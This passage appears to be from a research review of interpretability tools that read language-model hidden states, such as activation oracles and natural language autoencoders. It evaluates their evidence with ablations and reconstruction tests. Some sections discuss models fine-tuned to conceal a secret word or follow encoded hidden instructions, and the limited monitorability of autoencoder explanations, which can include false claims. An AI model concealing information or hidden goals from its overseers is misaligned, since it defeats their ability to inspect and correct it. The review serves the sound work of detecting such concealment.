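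The context-prediction task raises a different concern because it directly trains the oracle in text inversion, the recovery of source text from hidden states. The oracle learns to predict earlier tokens from later states. In a comparison of two training sets of 400,000 examples each, using this task for 60 per cent of one set improved most of the oracle's scores. Some of that gain could come from better text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives the same confound as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and identifies problems with both the LatentQA dataset and the context-prediction task.

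### Retraining without the hidden state

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct test of the vector's contribution. In one task, a reading model predicts the result of a causal patch. The source text might be "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers that includes France and Italy. The researchers patch in a vector from the same position in a run on "Rome is the capital of", across a block of eight or nine layers, and record the inspected model's answer. The reading model receives the source text, the token position, the layers and the vector, and has to say whether the answer changes and give the resulting answer.

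They then retrained the reading model with one of these inputs missing. The table shows how often it got both parts right, in per cent:

| What the reading model has | Inspected model Qwen3-8B | Inspected model Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| No vector | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| No layer numbers | 65.0 | 49.7 |
| No token position | 63.9 | 47.3 |
| All inputs, but the reader is the other model | 54.1 | 41.7 |
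| All inputs, but no training | 5.0 | 3.2 |

In the first four rows, the reading model is a trained copy of the inspected model. The source text stays in the prompt throughout.

Removing the vector lowers the score by 4.1 and 3.4 points, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.7. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance, so the vector contributes something. But a reading model that isn't given the vector still gets about 93 per cent of the full score.

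The researchers balanced the training data so that about half the patches changed the answer, because otherwise the reading model could have learned to give the majority label. But the patch's location alone is still often enough to predict whether the answer changes. In Llama's training set, patches in layers 8 to 15 at the original answer's place in the list changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases, while patches at an unrelated answer in the same layers changed it in 183 of 876. The reading model can also work out the original answer from the source text.

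Qwen without the vector also does better than Llama with it. Li, Guo and colleagues take a model's advantage in explaining itself as evidence of privileged access to its own internals. But much of the advantage on this task could arise because a copy of Qwen is good at predicting Qwen's answers to written questions, which doesn't require reading a hidden state.

The ablation shows that the benchmark barely requires the vector, but it doesn't show that the fully trained reading model ignores the vector. A model can rely on one input even when another would have worked almost as well. A researcher could test this by giving the trained model a mismatched hidden state without retraining it.

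In another of their tasks, the model describes what activates a given direction in the hidden states, and the prompt contains no source text. Llama scored 76.2 out of 100 on directions it had not seen in training, as judged by another language model. An untrained copy scored 40.1, even with the best of five attempts. A baseline that looked up the most similar training direction and reused its description scored 58.5. The direction clearly matters, but using it only to select an existing description from the training data is enough to get most of the score.

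### Secrets that the source text doesn't contain

The developers' best evidence comes from models trained to conceal a word. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Each copy has a different word. Karvonen and colleagues collected hidden states from prompts that don't contain the word, and asked an oracle trained only on the original Gemma to name it. The oracle did so in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

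This design has a built-in control because the 20 copies receive the same prompts. A reading model that didn't use the vectors would have no way to tell the copies apart, so with one answer per copy it could average at most 5 per cent. Recovering the source text wouldn't help either. The extra 16 points are good evidence that information about the secret reaches the hidden states, though it may not be the word itself. If the states of a copy trained on "gold" conveyed only that the secret was shiny and valuable, the oracle could supply "gold" from its own knowledge, much as a Patchscope can turn "France" into "Paris".

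The other results are harder to interpret:

- **Hidden instructions.** The oracle recovered 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Here the source prompt does contain the secret, in an encoded form that the inspected model has learned to decode.
- **The user's gender.** An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data reached 91 per cent with its best learning rate, a setting for how fast training changes the weights, but 65 per cent with the second best. There are only two possible answers.
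- **Invented biographies.** On a new version of the test with shuffled facts, accuracy for the open models rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with all three kinds of data. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but the different training mixtures made no clear difference to it.

The rise from 5 to 14 per cent could reflect both better reading of the hidden state and better guessing, because training also teaches a model to answer with a plausible food or sport. Scoring each answer against the facts about the other people would separate these two effects without new runs.

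In another test, the oracle received the difference between the states of a fine-tuned model and the original model on the same prompt. Subtracting the states removes what the prompt contributes to both. An agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. An earlier method based partly on Patchscopes did about as well, but needed tuning for each task.

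Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles also guess wrong often, partly because they were never trained to express uncertainty. On Taboo, about four in five answers were wrong, and the wording of an answer doesn't show whether it is a guess.

### Rebuilding the state from its description

Training on questions requires somebody to write the correct answers, and nobody has a list of what a hidden state contains. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by testing whether a description is good enough to rebuild the state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together:

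1. A verbaliser receives a hidden state at a placeholder in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
2. A reconstructor reads the description, without the hidden state, and produces a vector.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards both models when the new vector is close to the original.

*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's introduction to the method, says the developers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the state encodes. They count an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction".

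Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the reward for a state $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat z$ as

$$r = -2\,(1 - \cos(z, \hat z))$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. With all vectors rescaled to the same length, it is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[2(1 - \cos(z, \hat z))\right]}{\sigma^2}$$

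where $\sigma^2$ measures how far the states typically lie from their mean.

This measure gives no credit for content that comes only from the prompt. Suppose that the verbaliser ignored the vector and always wrote the same sentence. The reconstructor could then do no better than to output the mean direction every time. If the mean state is $m$ times as long as a single state, with $m$ between 0 and 1, the average error is $2(1-m)$ and the variance is $1-m^2$. The score is

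$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{2(1-m)}{1-m^2} = -\frac{1-m}{1+m}$$

which is below zero. A positive score on the same states therefore shows that the descriptions carry information about individual states, and neither the fixed prompt nor the prior could produce it alone.

But the reward depends on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, not on whether the description is true. If the verbaliser always wrote "Lima" for France and the reconstructor learned to turn "Lima" back into France's vector, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was wrong. More likely, the verbaliser would get the topic right but add false details, which the reconstructor can ignore.

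Training data can supply such details. Before reinforcement learning, the verbaliser learns to imitate a set of prepared explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that changed only this set. An autoencoder that started from implausible explanations ended with a reconstruction score of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard one. But a language model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard one. The share of claims that look plausible can therefore differ tenfold with little change in reconstruction, although it is unclear how reliable the judge was.

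Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report from their own evaluations that explanations "grow more informative over training". In Zhang and Turner's standard autoencoder, however, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. These findings are compatible because a description can become more useful for rebuilding a vector while more of its claims become implausible.

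### Identifying a state without describing it correctly

Another way to use a description as evidence is retrieval, which tests whether the description leads back to the right hidden state among many. Denamganaï reports that Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found the right state among 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases. However, linear probes classified the same states better than Chalnev's trained reader. Chalnev concluded that retrieval mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

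Picking one state from 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, which a few correct facts can provide. Suppose the source texts vary in topic, language and type of request, with ten equally common values of each. Those three facts distinguish 1,000 combinations, so every other claim in the description could be false without affecting retrieval.

Denamganaï tested this on one published autoencoder, which describes hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Denamganaï gave the reconstructor the original description of a state and a competing one, and counted how often the original produced the vector closer to the state. It did so in all 320 comparisons when the competitor described another conversation. When the competitor differed from the original in a single claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the original produced the closer vector only 60.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent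 interval 47.1 to 72.8, over 35 conversations).

The size of the reconstruction error shows why. The table gives the average increase in the angle between the rebuilt vector and the real state:

| Replacement for the original description | Added error, in degrees |
|---|---|
| One false claim, almost every word unchanged | 0.06 |
| Light paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.78 |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86 |

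True descriptions in new wording worsened the results more than false descriptions in the original wording. In the retrieval test, the false descriptions also led to the right state among 40 in 94.9 per cent of cases, compared with 95.0 per cent for the originals.

A typical paraphrase by a model outside the pair did only 2.1 per cent as much damage as a description of another conversation. The reconstructor therefore evidently reads ordinary English, and a private code between the two models is not the main explanation. In about one paraphrase in twenty, however, the damage exceeded 25 per cent, and it wasn't possible to predict which ones from reading the text.

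The experiment shows that, for this autoencoder, the reward barely changes when a description contains one false claim, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence for any single detail. It does not show that 60.2 per cent is an upper limit on how well a human monitor could do. Denamganaï treats the figure as a limit because the reconstructor can compare its result with the real state and a human can't. But the experiment assumes that the original description is true, and a person who had read "trademark" in it could easily choose "trademark" over "copyright". That assumption may also distort the score, because if the original claim was already wrong, there was no true description for the reconstructor to select.

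### Changing the vector under a fixed prompt

Better evidence for particular words comes from changing the vector in a known way and checking whether the words change with it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this by applying word-vector arithmetic to hidden states. For example, they would have the verbaliser describe the vector for Paris − France + Italy, where the expected answer, "Rome", appears in none of the three inputs.

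The researchers tested about 30,000 combinations on autoencoders for four models. When they took the states at the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted one. The third word alone might lead the verbaliser to name the fourth, as "Italy" might lead to "Rome", so the researchers also had it describe the third word's state without the arithmetic. Even for analogies where that state never produced the fourth word, the combined vector did so in 77 to 82 per cent of descriptions. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the vector.

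This doesn't settle whether the vector contained "Rome" or only "capital of Italy", in which case the verbaliser could have filled in "Rome" from memory. The result was also less general than these figures suggest, because only the autoencoder for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, passed both of the researchers' checks on states from later positions in the prompt.

They also tested the Taboo models by subtracting the original model's state from the fine-tuned model's at each position and having the verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the source text consists of formatting and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." That text is the same for every secret word, so recovering it would not reveal the secret. The verbaliser's prompt is also the same, so the choice of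 word has to come from the vector. On the harder task of detecting models whose training included bad advice, the autoencoders did better than a method that saw only the models' outputs, but worse than the best methods for comparing two models.
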